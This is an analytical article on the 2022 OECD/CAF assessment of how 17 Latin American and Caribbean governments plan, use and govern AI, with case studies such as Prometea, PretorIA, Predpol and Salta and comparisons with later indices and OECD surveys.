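# The 2022 OECD and CAF report on artificial intelligence in Latin American and Caribbean governments

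## What the report is and how it assessed 17 governments

OECD/CAF's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022) assesses how 17 national governments in Latin America and the Caribbean were planning, using and controlling artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards and reviews policy. CAF is the Development Bank of Latin America, and its initials come from its original name, Corporación Andina de Fomento. The two organisations examined each government's plans for AI, the systems its public bodies had tried, the ethical safeguards around those systems, and the leadership, data, money and skills supporting them. They made 13 recommendations.

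Most of the evidence dates from 2020 and 2021. AI in the region's governments then included chatbots for public enquiries, a system that helped Colombia's Constitutional Court select cases, and a model in the Argentine province of Salta that predicted which teenagers would leave school. By mid-2020, more than 60 countries worldwide had a national AI strategy, a government document that sets a country's goals and actions for AI. Seven of the 17 governments had or were writing one.

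### Authors and readers

The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) and its Digital Government and Data Unit worked on the report with CAF. Jamie Berryhill, an innovation specialist at OPSI, and Ricardo Zapata, a consultant on digital government policy, drafted the text. Four analysts from the Digital Government and Data Unit contributed, colleagues elsewhere in the OECD commented, and CAF's staff supplied guidance and material. The OECD's Public Governance Committee approved the report on 14 January 2022, and the OECD published it on 22 March.

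The report was written for the governments it assessed, which were also its main informants and later reviewed the drafts. In the foreword, the OECD gives three aims: to help these governments understand the regional baseline, to identify steps each could take, and "optimally" to bring them to work together across borders. The report was the first product of a larger OECD and CAF review of digital government in the region. The OECD had written about AI in government before, notably in a 2019 primer for public servants, but this was its first study of the subject in a single region.

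### The OECD AI Principles

Much of the assessment of ethics rests on a standard that the OECD's member countries adopted in May 2019, the OECD AI Principles. Five of them are values for trustworthy AI, which the OECD lists as follows:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability, the second of these being the degree to which people can learn how and why a system reached a result
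- robustness, security and safety
- accountability, meaning that those who develop, deploy or operate a system answer for its proper functioning

Five recommendations accompany the values: governments should invest in research and development, foster the data and infrastructure that AI needs, set policies that let trustworthy systems come into use, prepare workers, and co-operate internationally.

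The Principles are an OECD Recommendation, which is not legally binding. Member countries attach "great moral force" to Recommendations and adopt them when they are ready to make the political commitment. At the time of the report, 46 countries had formally committed to the Principles as adherents, including seven of the 17: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru. Those seven had about 85% of the 17 countries' population. OECD/CAF used the 2019 text, which the OECD revised in 2024.

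Adhering to the OECD's AI principles is separate from writing national ones, and the distinction is important for the ratings. Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay had published national AI principles, in draft or final form, and Brazil had committed to doing so. Uruguay had done this without adhering to the OECD's principles, while Costa Rica adhered to them but had not published its own.

### From interviews to ratings

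From the summer of 2020, the OECD and CAF interviewed senior leaders and practitioners in the region's governments. Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Paraguay and Uruguay also organised in-depth fact-finding missions, so the team probably knew those four administrations better than the others. For Panama, it could draw on an OECD mission from November 2018.

The second source was a 2020 survey of each country's digital government agency, the central body that leads a government's digital work. Several questions called for judgements, such as whether unclear accountability held back the use of data or whether digital teams in the public sector reflected the wider society. One agency answered for a whole administration, often on matters in its own charge. The answers about diversity illustrate the risk of relying on these judgements. Many agencies considered their teams diverse, but OECD/CAF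 found hardly any guidance on making them so, a combination they called "somewhat contradictory". They could not check the make-up of the teams within the scope of the study, and they warned of possible blind spots.

The OECD/CAF survey also had missing answers. Only 11 governments answered whether insufficient guidance on the ethical use of data was a barrier, and seven of them (64%) called it a strong or moderate one. Depending on how the other six would have answered, the share among all 17 could be anywhere from 41% to 76%. The finding that most agencies felt a lack of guidance therefore holds for the respondents but is only likely for the region.

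The team used desk research to fill gaps left by the interviews and questionnaires. They collected each country's AI strategies, laws, ethical frameworks and guidelines and compared them with the OECD AI Principles. This was the easiest part of the work for readers to check, since they can look up a law, but it had two weaknesses. First, OECD/CAF acknowledge that public information on AI systems in government was scarce. Mexico's 2018 strategy, an important document, was not publicly available, and the team could not get the Mexican government to clarify its status. Second, the material included many promises that were not yet in effect. Peru's strategy, for example, was still a draft, and OECD/CAF concede that most of the transparency commitments they list were not yet actionable.

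Each government then had two periods of several weeks to comment, first on the initial findings and later on the near-final ones. The team incorporated these comments and any supplementary information into the final version. This kind of review helps catch errors and missing documents, but it does so unevenly, because governments have much more reason to point out achievements the drafters overlooked than ones they overrated. Outside experts and other stakeholders also commented on drafts, which probably offset some of this bias.

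The report used all this material to rate countries' capacities separately on 17 topics. Eight concern ethics and the make-up of teams, five concern governance, including leadership and experimentation, and four concern what OECD/CAF call enablers: funding, skills inside government, outside expertise, and infrastructure. One rating level is labelled "demonstrates solid commitment", and at least one level is higher.

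OECD and CAF say in the introduction that the ratings combine survey results, interviews, research and validation by governments. They give no scoring rule there, such as how much weight a law carries relative to an interview or what a country would have to do to move up a level. The ratings are therefore expert judgements that readers can challenge on the evidence but cannot recalculate.

### Five groups, and no ranking

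The executive summary condenses the assessment into five groups. The last column of the table shows which members adhered to the OECD AI Principles at the time.

| OECD/CAF's description | Countries | Adherents |
|---|---|---|
| Regional leaders, with well-considered strategies and approaches in place "to some extent" | Colombia, Uruguay | Colombia |
| Leadership on several issues and strong commitment to implementation, at a lower level of maturity | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru | All four |
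| Solid commitment, but Costa Rica needs more support in some areas and Mexico's priorities are unclear | Costa Rica, Mexico | Both |
| Initial capacity, for instance through data protection laws | Barbados and Panama; to a slightly lesser extent the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Jamaica and Paraguay | None |
| Significant effort needed, and potentially support from other countries | Bolivia, Trinidad and Tobago, Venezuela | None |

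OECD and CAF write that their comparisons between countries are "not intended to serve as a ranking." Their stated purpose was to show governments whom they could learn from and who might need help. They suggest, for example, that in a joint regional project Argentina could guide the work on experimentation, Brazil on interoperability (the ability of different systems to exchange data) and Panama on infrastructure. Panama is in the fourth group, so its role as a guide makes sense only if one compares countries topic by topic.

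The executive summary, however, uses words such as "leaders", "lower level of maturity" and "slightly lesser extent", which rank the groups and even some countries within a group. People have understandably read the result as a ranking. *OECD report suggests Colombia set benchmark for AI implementation*, a trade article in Security Journal Americas, said that Colombia "came in ahead of" Uruguay and six other countries, although the executive summary places Colombia and Uruguay side by side.

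Colombia had set up a Mission of Experts in Artificial Intelligence, a group of ten national and international specialists who met regularly to advise on policy. According to the same Security Journal Americas article, its supporters included CAF, the Inter-American Development Bank and the World Bank. CAF was therefore supporting AI policy work in Colombia while co-writing an assessment that put the country in the top group. Development banks normally back such projects, and the connection alone is no reason to doubt Colombia's place.

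### The automatic minimum rating

A more serious problem is that, according to the notes under the figures, OECD/CAF placed every adherent to the OECD AI Principles at "demonstrates solid commitment" or higher on five of the ethics topics: legal and ethical frameworks, safeguards against bias, explainability, safety and security, and accountability. This guaranteed seven of the 17 countries a minimum rating on each of these topics that the other ten did not have.

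Adhering to the Principles was enough for Costa Rica to be rated "solid commitment" on all five topics. It had no principles of its own and was still working with the Inter-American Development Bank on a roadmap for a national AI strategy and an accompanying ethical framework. OECD/CAF cite no Costa Rican law, guideline or tool in the chapter's discussion of the five topics. They mention the country later for a digital code that recommends teams with a mix of specialists.

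Uruguay had much more documentation. Its 2019 strategy for AI in government contained nine general principles, including a requirement that every AI-based solution have a clearly identifiable person responsible for its actions. Its digital agency had also written an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that public bodies complete to judge the risks of an automated system and the safeguards it needs. The report notes that the principles cover transparency but do not mention explainability, though the questionnaire does consider it. Because Uruguay was not an adherent, each of its ratings depended on documents like these. An adherent would have been rated at least "solid commitment" even with no document at all.

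Uruguay still ended up among the leaders, so the rule did not visibly harm it, but smaller countries had more to lose. Barbados and Jamaica had recent, binding data protection laws that gave people a right to know when an automated process was making decisions about them, and to know about the algorithmic processes involved. Because neither country was an adherent, each had to earn the explainability rating that adherents received automatically for a non-binding commitment.

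There is a case for the rule. Adherence is a public act by a government, and OECD/CAF argue that it can be interpreted as a solid commitment to safety or accountability. Read literally, the label means only that a government has made such a commitment. But the figures' titles refer to "capacities", and a government can commit to accountability without yet having the capacity for it. A few pages earlier, OECD/CAF themselves call principles a probably necessary but "not necessarily sufficient" condition for trustworthy use. In their survey, seven governments complained of insufficient ethical guidance, including several that had adhered to the OECD's principles, written their own, or both. It is also awkward that the OECD gave governments credit for adhering to a standard it wrote.

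The rule prevents adherents from being rated below "solid commitment" on these five topics, so any country rated lower must be a non-adherent. This pattern is not evidence that adherence improves a government's AI ethics, because it results from an assumption built into the ratings.

The introduction gives no formula for turning topic ratings into the five groups, so it is hard to say how much the automatic minimum affected them. The top three groups consist of the seven adherents and Uruguay. All of these countries except Costa Rica had a national strategy or were writing one, and no country in the lower groups did, so most of the grouping would probably be the same without the minimum. Costa Rica's place is the most open to doubt. The executive summary credits it with having "demonstrated solid commitment", which is the wording of the minimum level and suggests that the minimum may have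 helped place it there.

### The 2026 Latin American AI Index

A newer comparison covers nearly the same countries. The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, known by its Spanish initials ILIA, comes from Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), which presented the fourth edition in October 2026. According to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026*, it scores 20 countries on 126 sub-indicators and sorts them into three classes:

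- "Pioneers": Chile (71.4 points), Brazil (68.4) and Uruguay (67.0).
- "Adopters": Colombia (56.8), Costa Rica (56.0), Argentina (55.6), Peru (52.7), Mexico (52.0), Ecuador (51.8), the Dominican Republic (45.1), Panama (39.3), El Salvador (37.9) and Trinidad and Tobago (35.5).
- "Explorers", all below 35 points: Paraguay, Jamaica, Cuba, Guatemala, Bolivia, Honduras and Venezuela, as listed in TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026).

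Barbados is the only one of OECD/CAF's 17 countries that the index leaves out.

Uruguay is in the top class of both assessments, and Bolivia and Venezuela are in the bottom class of both. The countries in between moved more than one might expect. Colombia, a regional leader in 2022, is fourth in the index, ten points behind Uruguay. Chile and Brazil, which OECD/CAF considered less mature than Colombia, are well ahead of it. Trinidad and Tobago, in OECD/CAF's lowest group, now scores above Jamaica and Paraguay, which OECD/CAF placed one group higher.

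The two assessments measure different things, so this does not show that Colombia declined or that the earlier judgement was wrong. OECD/CAF assessed whether governments had the rules, leadership and resources to use AI in their own work. ILIA measures a whole country's AI "ecosystem" in three dimensions: enabling factors; research, development and adoption; and governance. It counts computing power, and Brazil has 87.7% of the region's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. It also counts business use, which stands at 27.6% of large companies and 6.8% of small ones. A country can do well on such measures while its ministries do little with AI, and the reverse is also possible.

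Argentina's scores vary widely depending on what is measured. Canal-AR reports 52.7 points for enabling factors, 48.4 for research, development and adoption, and 70.3 for governance. The published total is 55.6, below the plain average of 57.1. If the total is a weighted average, governance must count for less than a third of it, although it is the dimension closest to what OECD/CAF examined.

The two also differ in method. ILIA converts its indicators to a common scale, estimates missing values and applies weights. A published annex describes these steps, and the one for the previous edition is CEPAL's *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (2026). This makes the index easier to check than OECD/CAF's ratings, but its scores also allow comparisons of a tenth of a point that the underlying data may not support, so Mexico's lead of 0.2 points over Ecuador means little.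 ILIA also has a connection to a country it ranks, as CAF had with Colombia. A Chilean centre compiles the index, and Chile has come first in all four editions.

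## AI systems in use and the safeguards around them

OECD/CAF described about 40 AI projects in the region and examined the rules meant to protect the people affected. The projects mostly sped up paperwork, answered public enquiries, screened people for COVID-19, guided police and inspectors, or supported health care. Many were early pilots or used simple, proven techniques. Fighting corruption and preventing school dropout stood out compared with other regions, based on what the OECD had observed in earlier work rather than a count of projects. Brazil's federal audit office, for instance, had a backlog of more than 15,000 transfer agreements, so it built a model that graded them by risk and let agencies close low-risk files sooner. Chile, Uruguay and the Mexican state of Jalisco were developing systems to identify pupils likely to leave school.

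### Prometea in Buenos Aires

The Public Prosecutor's Office of the city of Buenos Aires and IALAB, an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires law faculty, developed Prometea in 2017 to draft routine legal documents. An official enters a case number, and the system proposes a solution in about twenty seconds, according to Inter-American Law Review's *Prometea*. The official then answers a few prompts and edits the draft, and a prosecutor decides whether to accept it. The system was trained on around 300,000 court documents. Apolitical's *Prometea* reports that only about 2,000 of them were rulings.

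According to the OECD and CAF, Prometea could help prepare 1,000 indictments in 45 working days, compared with 174 without the system. They also report that it helped resolve 658 cases on housing, work and disability rights between October 2017 and mid-2020, or about 20 a month. The figure of 1,000 indictments therefore probably reflects what the system can do with one routine type of document, not the office's everyday output.

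In 149 housing reports, the prosecutors' decisions matched the system's proposals 90% of the time. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the prosecutors and the system could both be wrong, and prosecutors who saw a proposal before deciding may have followed it.

Other sources give different numbers for Prometea. The *Inter-American Law Review* reports 96% accuracy and 1,000 rulings on drunk drivers in 26 days, while the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* reports that it automated about half of the prosecutors' ordinary workload. These figures may concern different tasks and are hard to compare without knowing how each source defined accuracy or workload.

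Some published accounts of Prometea come from the people who made it. Corvalán (2020), who led the team that built the system, presented it in *Prometea* as a way to "exponentially expedite" the work of the justice service. OECD/CAF drew on Argentina's national AI strategy, an entry in an OECD database, a newspaper article and a critical paper on legal liability. OECD/CAF also reported that civil society groups doubted whether anyone could explain Prometea's proposals well enough to satisfy due process. However, an entry by fAIr LAC, an initiative of the Inter-American Development Bank, lists "prediction without black box" among Prometea's functions.

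In 2024 the prosecutors began exploring ChatGPT for analysing cases and drafting decisions. The Living Library describes this move to generative AI as the culmination, for Corvalán, of a years-long transformation of the office. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* reports that using ChatGPT cut drafting time from an hour to 10 minutes. A language model's draft is probably harder to trace to earlier rulings than one Prometea assembled, so the objection about explanations has become more pressing.

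### PretorIA at Colombia's Constitutional Court

Anyone in Colombia can file a *tutela*, a petition for immediate protection of a fundamental right. The Constitutional Court selects some of these cases to set precedents. At the time of the OECD/CAF study, the court received more than 2,000 petitions a day, and a person needed about 36 minutes to read and analyse one. Reviewing them all would have taken about 150 people working eight hours a day.

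PretorIA reads the petitions, checks whether they meet preset criteria, and presents the results as reports and statistics. The judges still make the selection. IALAB supplied the first version in early 2019 as an adaptation of Prometea. Civil society groups objected that it was opaque and might conflict with Colombian laws on data protection and transparency.

After several discussions with them, the court changed the technology. The mid-2020 version replaced neural networks, whose internal calculations are hard to interpret, with topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together in documents. OECD/CAF call the new version fully explainable. This is their best example of outside criticism improving a system before it was in routine use.

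An explainable system can still make mistakes, and OECD/CAF do not report how often PretorIA overlooks an important petition. That would be the most serious error, because it might mean that nobody reads the petition in full. It is also unclear how far along the system was. OECD/CAF say that the new version had been launched, but *IA e inclusión*, a civil society study by Derechos Digitales, describes PretorIA as still in development.

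The court's workload has grown considerably. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026) cites an *El Tiempo* headline in which the court's new president, Paola Meneses, gives a figure of 5,000 petitions a day. At 36 minutes each, they would take 375 people working eight-hour days.

The Corte Constitucional held in ruling T-323 that the judge in a case must be a human being, according to a bulletin from the court (2024). The case concerned a judge who had asked ChatGPT about the health rights of children with autism and included the questions and answers in the reasoning of a judgment. PretorIA seems compatible with the ruling as long as it only sorts petitions.

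### Predpol in Uruguay

Uruguay's government bought Predpol, a commercial program for predicting where crimes will occur, at the end of 2013. It used Interior Ministry data on the type, place, date and time of crimes to map high-risk areas where the police could send patrols. The model's design was not public. Critics also worried that biased records would bias the predictions. If officers had recorded more crime in poor districts because they patrolled them more heavily, the program would direct patrols back to those districts.

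In 2017 the ministry tested Predpol in half of Montevideo's police stations, while the other half used annual statistical reports from the police's information directorate. OECD/CAF report that the ministry found no significant difference between the two sets of predictions and stopped using Predpol.

This is the strongest evidence in the four cases, because it includes a comparison group and the ministry had no obvious reason to publish a poor result for its own purchase. It suggests that the program offered no clear advantage over a simpler method. OECD/CAF do not give the number of stations or the size of the difference, so a small benefit remains possible. The test also could not establish whether the program was biased. If both methods relied on the same police records, they would have shared any bias in them.

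### Salta's predictions about teenagers

The Argentine province of Salta used machine learning to predict which teenagers would become pregnant or drop out of school. The model was trained on data from low-income districts of the city of Salta in 2016 and 2017, including age, ethnicity, country of origin, household size, access to hot water, and whether a girl was or had been pregnant. In 2018 it gave 418 children and adolescents a probability of more than 70% of dropping out of school, and 250 adolescent girls and young women a similarly high probability of pregnancy. The province responded with a support scheme for families.

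The two totals count everyone the model flagged, including any it flagged wrongly. According to OECD/CAF, researchers found that the developers had evaluated the model on data they had also used to train it. A model can do well on such a test by reproducing patterns specific to the people in its training data, so the result overstates how accurate it will be for other people. The provincial government later said it had changed the evaluation data.

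Other objections would have remained even with a better test. The data covered only vulnerable groups, and past pregnancies may have had different causes from future ones. The people affected could not learn how or why the model had reached its result. Critics also argued that the project took too little account of the social inequality behind the outcomes it predicted. Even with a perfectly accurate list of girls at risk, the province would still have needed evidence about which kind of help worked.

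### The limits of the case reports

Reports like these can show that a government tried a system, how it was supposed to work, and sometimes why officials changed or dropped it. They provide little evidence of how common such systems are or how well they usually work. Agencies have reason to publicise successes, and critics focus on systems that seem dangerous, so ordinary failures probably receive the least attention.

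Speed is also easier to measure than public benefit. Prometea's figures show how much time it saved, but someone facing eviction would care more about whether the opinion in their case was right. Of the four cases, only Predpol's includes a comparison that lets readers judge whether the AI did better than the alternative.

### National principles and data protection laws

Four countries had national AI principles. Mexico published a list of 14 in 2018, and Uruguay followed in 2019. Chile and Colombia issued drafts in 2020, and Colombia launched its final version in October 2021. These documents mostly cover the same topics as the OECD AI Principles but adapt them to local priorities. For example, Colombia added the rights of children and adolescents, and Chile added environmental sustainability. Only Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay had included accountability in their strategies or principles,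 and in most cases OECD/CAF found no clear evidence that it had been implemented.

Data protection laws provided binding safeguards. Barbados, Brazil, Jamaica, Panama and Peru gave people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, such as those about their creditworthiness, health or performance at work. Brazil also let people ask for the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, although companies could protect trade secrets.

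OECD/CAF found three gaps in these laws. They generally did not let people contest or appeal automated decisions, they did not consider how AI might help or hinder wider social goals, and their focus on data limited how far they applied to later uses such as machine learning. The first gap seems the most serious for individuals, because someone could learn that an automated process had refused them a benefit, and even why, but have no way to get the refusal reviewed.

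Laws that give people rights against automated decisions may also fail to cover systems that only advise. In Buenos Aires, a prosecutor formally decided each case, so such a law might not have applied to Prometea even where its proposal determined the outcome in practice.

### Colombia's ethical framework and dashboards

Colombia did more than most countries to connect principles to procedures. Its framework combines ten principles, including transparency, human control and non-discrimination, with 14 tools for public and private bodies. One tool, an algorithm assessment, continuously tracks the AI systems in the public sector and how they apply the principles. Another gives citizens understandable explanations of those systems.

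The government also told OECD/CAF about several monitoring tools. The GovCo dashboard described each public AI project and its progress, and a second dashboard let citizens see how projects were applying the ethical principles. SisCONPES tracked every action in the national AI strategy. OECD/CAF found hardly any comparable monitoring elsewhere in the region. Such dashboards can show the public which systems exist, but they depend on agencies reporting fully. OECD/CAF give no example of an agency correcting a system because of a dashboard.

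A later OECD survey, reported in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), used a stricter standard for public disclosure. It found that only six of 36 member countries had an open register of government algorithms in 2023 and 2024. Colombia was not one of them, despite its earlier dashboards. In 2025 and 2026, Colombia issued further directives or guidelines to help the public understand how and why the government uses AI.

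### Impact assessments in Mexico and Uruguay

Mexico and Uruguay were the only countries with official guides for assessing the impact of algorithms in public administration. Mexico's, which it adapted from a Canadian model in 2018, worked in three steps:

1. Officials answered questions about five dimensions of a system: its use of data, the process, its autonomy and functions, its impact on people, companies and society, and its impact on government operations.
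2. Each answer produced a score. A multiplier then took account of how many areas the effect reached, such as physical or mental health, regulations, or the institution's reputation.
3. The results gave a score for each dimension and an overall impact level from I to IV.

A system reached level IV if, for example, at least two dimensions, including its socio-economic scope, had a high or very high impact. The public body then had the following duties:

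| Stage | Duties at level IV |
|---|---|
| Before implementation | Register the system with the Digital Government Unit, report ethical concerns, risks and possible unplanned uses, and fund research into its impact |
| During implementation | Test robustness, reliability and integrity every quarter, publish information about the training data and the model's design, and describe the model and its expected impact to the public |
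| After implementation | Explain to users how and why the system reached a decision, and publish information on effectiveness and efficiency every six months |

These duties would have made a system much easier to scrutinise, but the list in the OECD/CAF report does not include a right of appeal or a power for the Digital Government Unit to reject a system. The guide also came from a previous administration, and it was unclear whether the new leadership supported it.

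Uruguay's digital agency has a less formal tool, a questionnaire for project teams called the Algorithmic Impact Study. It covers a system's social impact, algorithm, data, risks and procedural fairness. Some questions need only a yes or no, such as whether the system will replace a human decision. OECD/CAF describe the questionnaire as a way to identify aspects that need more attention, and they mention no scores or duties like Mexico's. Teams could therefore choose whether to act on the problems they find before going ahead.

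### An illustration: Uruguay's questions and the Salta system

Uruguay's questionnaire did not apply in Argentina. The following answers are hypothetical and rely on what OECD/CAF report about Salta.

- **Are the effects of the decision reversible?** The team could choose between "reversible", "probably reversible", "difficult to reverse" and "irreversible". A family could presumably leave the support scheme, so that effect looks reversible. The stigma of an official prediction that a girl will become pregnant would be much harder to undo if other people learned of it.
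- **Is there an appeal process?** OECD/CAF mention none. An appeal would also have been difficult to argue, because the people affected could not find out how the model had reached its result.
- **Can a human override the system?** Officials could probably have ignored a prediction when deciding whom to help, so the team might have answered yes. But without reasons for the prediction, officials would have had little basis for deciding when to ignore it.

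Before the system was in use, the questions would have drawn attention to the lack of an appeal. They would not have revealed the reused evaluation data, because finding it required checking how the developers had tested the model.

### Unfinished commitments

OECD and CAF considered most transparency commitments not yet actionable. Argentina's strategy, for example, supported explainable AI but specified no measures to achieve it. Peru's draft strategy proposed a register of public-sector algorithms but did not make clear whether the public could see it.

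Although Venezuela was in the lowest of the five groups, it had a binding rule that software adopted by the state had to be open and auditable. This could help experts inspect a program, but they could not tell from the source code alone why a trained model flagged a particular person.

Diversity within teams was the least addressed topic in the chapters on ethics and governance. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia endorsed it in their strategies, despite the general lack of guidance. OECD/CAF cite Salta as an example of the value of diverse and multi-disciplinary teams. Such teams may plausibly be valuable, but the evidence OECD/CAF offer is weak, since they also found it difficult to determine who had worked on the region's AI systems.

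### What the OECD found in 2025 and 2026

The OECD's global report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2025, examines 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government. These uses were most common in public services, justice and civic participation, and less common in policy evaluation, tax administration and civil service reform. Most relied on fixed rules or established machine learning, and generative AI was still relatively rare.

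The OECD warns against generalising from these 200 cases, but their distribution across government functions is similar to that in a database of about 700 systems in Latin America and the Caribbean. The largest category of activity in the regional database is enforcement, which includes predicting violations and supporting inspections, whereas public services and engagement come first in a comparable European database. This makes safeguards especially important in Latin America, because mistakes in enforcement can lead to unjustified investigations or penalties.

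When it presented the report, the OECD (2025) emphasised that many government projects remained pilots because agencies had trouble scaling them up. It also identified skills shortages, difficulty obtaining and sharing good data, high costs, outdated computer systems and weak evaluation. Strategies were common, but a lack of concrete guidance made them hard to put into practice, much as in Latin America a few years earlier.

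Richer countries had similar problems. In the OECD's 2026 survey, which covers 2023 and 2024, 14 of 36 members required a risk assessment before deploying a government AI system, and 11 audited systems afterwards. Only ten had measured the impact of any of their systems, and eight had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

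## National strategies, leadership, data and resources

The OECD and CAF examined how the 17 governments planned, led and resourced their use of AI. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had national AI strategies, either finished or in draft. All seven strategies covered the government's own use of AI, but in varying depth. Uruguay's dealt only with the public sector, while Chile's was mostly about industry.

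### Six tests of a strategy

The OECD could read six of the seven strategies in full, Peru's as a draft from May 2021. It checked each one for six features that make a plan easier to carry out and its authors easier to hold to account:

1. objectives with specific actions
2. measurable goals
3. a named body responsible for each action
4. time frames
5. a funding mechanism
6. an instrument for monitoring progress

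All six strategies contained specific actions. They differed on the other tests:

| Country | Measurable goals | Responsible bodies | Time frames | Funding and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | For each broad theme, not each action | For some actions | Neither |
| Brazil | One clear target | None noted | Generally none | Neither |
| Chile | Yes, in its action plan | For each action | Start dates but no deadlines | Neither |
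| Colombia | Yes | For each action | Yes | Both |
| Peru (draft) | Generally none | None noted | Generally none | Neither |
| Uruguay | For some actions | None noted | Generally none | Neither |

The executive summary credits "most" strategies with measurable goals. That is true only if one counts Uruguay, where some actions were open to interpretation.

Colombia's strategy is a CONPES document, a type of policy paper with presidential backing. It shows who must carry out each action, by when and with what funds, including how much money is needed, where it comes from (usually the national budget) and where it goes. Leadership was the weak point, because the strategy puts an AI office in the Presidency in charge, but OECD/CAF describe the presidential task force for AI as still being designed, with CAF's support.

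The one clear target in Brazil's AI strategy was to use AI in at least 12 public services by 2022. Anyone could check this by counting the services, but a simple chatbot would contribute as much to the total as a system that found patients a hospital bed sooner. Brazil's separate digital government strategy set more numerical targets for 2022, including 2,000 more digital professionals, six research partnerships, improvements to 30 data centres and moving services from 20 agencies to the cloud. Brazil's poor result on the six tests therefore understates how many measurable commitments it had made.

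The tests check whether a feature exists, not how good it is, so a plan with a tiny budget would pass the funding test. The OECD and CAF accept that passing the tests does not guarantee success. The tests also do not show whether a strategy will outlast the government that wrote it.

### Mexico's lapsed strategy

Mexico launched the region's first national AI strategy in March 2018, after a preparatory study that drew on more than 80 Mexican experts. It planned five actions: creating a cross-sector AI sub-commission, finding out how industry used AI and what it needed, consulting the public, promoting Mexico's role in international forums, and securing continuity between administrations by working towards an official national AI policy.

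A new administration took office nine months later. Officials who had worked on the strategy told OECD/CAF that a shift in priorities had halted much of the country's digital government work. IA2030.mx, a coalition of institutions from industry, civil society, universities and government, carried on, holding a national consultation and publishing a more comprehensive Mexican AI agenda in September 2020. The government listed this agenda among its efforts when reporting to the OECD's AI observatory, but it was unclear whether the government had adopted it as policy or whether the earlier strategy was still in force.

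This account comes largely from people whose work the new administration had dropped, and the government did not give its own version. The officials concluded that a strategy needs support from other branches and levels of government, as well as public and private funding. This is plausible, although a determined new president could probably still abandon a strategy that had that support and funding.

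Argentina may also have been moving away from its strategy, which the President's office had written. The original document was no longer on official websites, and OECD/CAF thought the strategy "no longer seems a priority", though officials said it remained in effect. On the six tests, Argentina still received full credit for its measurable goals.

### Leadership and co-ordination

The OECD had previously found that support from senior leaders, including politicians, was the most important factor in helping governments adopt new technologies. Officials from several of the 17 governments said in interviews that weak leadership was holding them back.

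At least half of the governments had chosen an organisation to lead on AI, and more than half of the digital government agencies surveyed agreed that senior leaders clearly supported AI in the public sector. According to OECD/CAF, governments that reported one mostly reported the other. This is weak evidence that appointing a lead organisation brings political support, because the agencies were judging their own superiors.

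Nearly all the agencies that responded also reported having a formal body to co-ordinate digital projects between ministries. Bolivia's council for information technology, for example, brings all branches of the state into working groups on subjects such as security and open data. Few countries had a body specifically for AI. OECD/CAF had not determined whether such bodies were useful, so their absence was not necessarily a weakness.

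Governments also needed support from their staff and the public. About 30% of public employees in Latin America worked in occupations at high risk of replacement by technology. In a global survey of more than 150,000 people, 49% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean worried that AI would be harmful, the highest share of any region. OECD/CAF found no active government campaigns to explain AI. It recommended that governments run them and include examples of how AI could relieve staff of routine tasks. Employees in at-risk occupations might reasonably want commitments about their jobs too.

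### Chief Data Officers and data strategies

An agency can do little with machine learning if its records are unreliable or it cannot use those of another ministry. OECD/CAF therefore checked whether countries had a national Chief Data Officer, the official responsible for how a government manages and uses data, and a strategy to guide that work.

Five agencies said their country had a Chief Data Officer or a comparable official. The OECD and CAF could not confirm Colombia's, a role the government was still defining. They found decrees creating the post in Brazil and Peru, and officials in Argentina and Mexico who had comparable roles but not the title. About half of OECD countries had a Chief Data Officer.

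OECD/CAF argue that the post benefits countries significantly, because those at the top of the OECD's open data index had made it a priority. But governments that care about data are likely both to create the post and to publish more data, so this pattern does not show that the post itself makes much difference.

Many ministries had data officers even where the central government did not. In Panama, ten institutions had one in 2019, but six of these officers worked only on open data, meaning data that anyone may use. An officer limited to open data may do little to help a ministry combine its own records for an AI system.

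Six agencies reported a single national strategy covering different aspects of data, and three more reported a narrower one, but OECD/CAF could confirm strategies only in Colombia and Uruguay. Colombia's consisted of several separate policies. Uruguay had the only clear, dedicated strategy, which set out 11 principles, including quality, access and security, but gave little detail on how to achieve them.

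### The companion review and newer figures

The OECD and CAF left most of their analysis of data to a companion review, which they expected to publish in 2022 as *Going Digital: The State of Digital Government in Latin America*. This is almost certainly the OECD's *Digital Government Review of Latin America and the Caribbean*, which came out on 8 September 2023 and covers the subjects they had announced.

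The later review confirmed that few governments had a dedicated data leader or a national data strategy. It also found that digital agencies usually led on data and focused on getting systems to exchange it, while other bodies often handled privacy, access to information or open data. Responsibilities were clearest for protecting personal data. Open data programmes had stalled because political support did not last, and some governments struggled to let citizens see who was using their data and why. The OECD recommended national data strategies that bring these policies together and connect them to AI strategies.

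The review was less favourable about co-ordination than the AI report. It found that 59% of countries had a body that brought together the digital leaders of different institutions, and that most of these bodies could only advise. The AI report's "nearly all" came from agencies' answers to a broader question, so both findings can be right. The review's narrower finding is a better guide to whether ministries follow a common plan.

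The newest regional comparison is the Digital Government Index for Latin America and the Caribbean, which the OECD (2024) produced with the Inter-American Development Bank. It covers 23 governments and uses data from January 2020 to October 2022. In early results, only 22% of the governments exchanged all five kinds of records in the index: identity, residence, civil registry, economic and tax, and health. Gaps in data sharing between agencies limit AI systems that need to combine records.

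Chile has since made rapid progress. Its score on the OECD's Digital Government Index rose by 0.39 in two years, to 0.79 out of 1 in the 2025 edition, which covers policies from 2023 and 2024. The OECD average was 0.70. Chile scored 0.87 for its use of data. Biometric Update's *South Korea, Australia, Portugal top OECD Digital Government Index for 2025* also lists Costa Rica among the countries with the largest gains. The index measures foundations such as policies and standards, and services may improve more slowly. The 2025 results mostly cover OECD countries, so the newest OECD figures for most of the region probably still describe 2022 or earlier.

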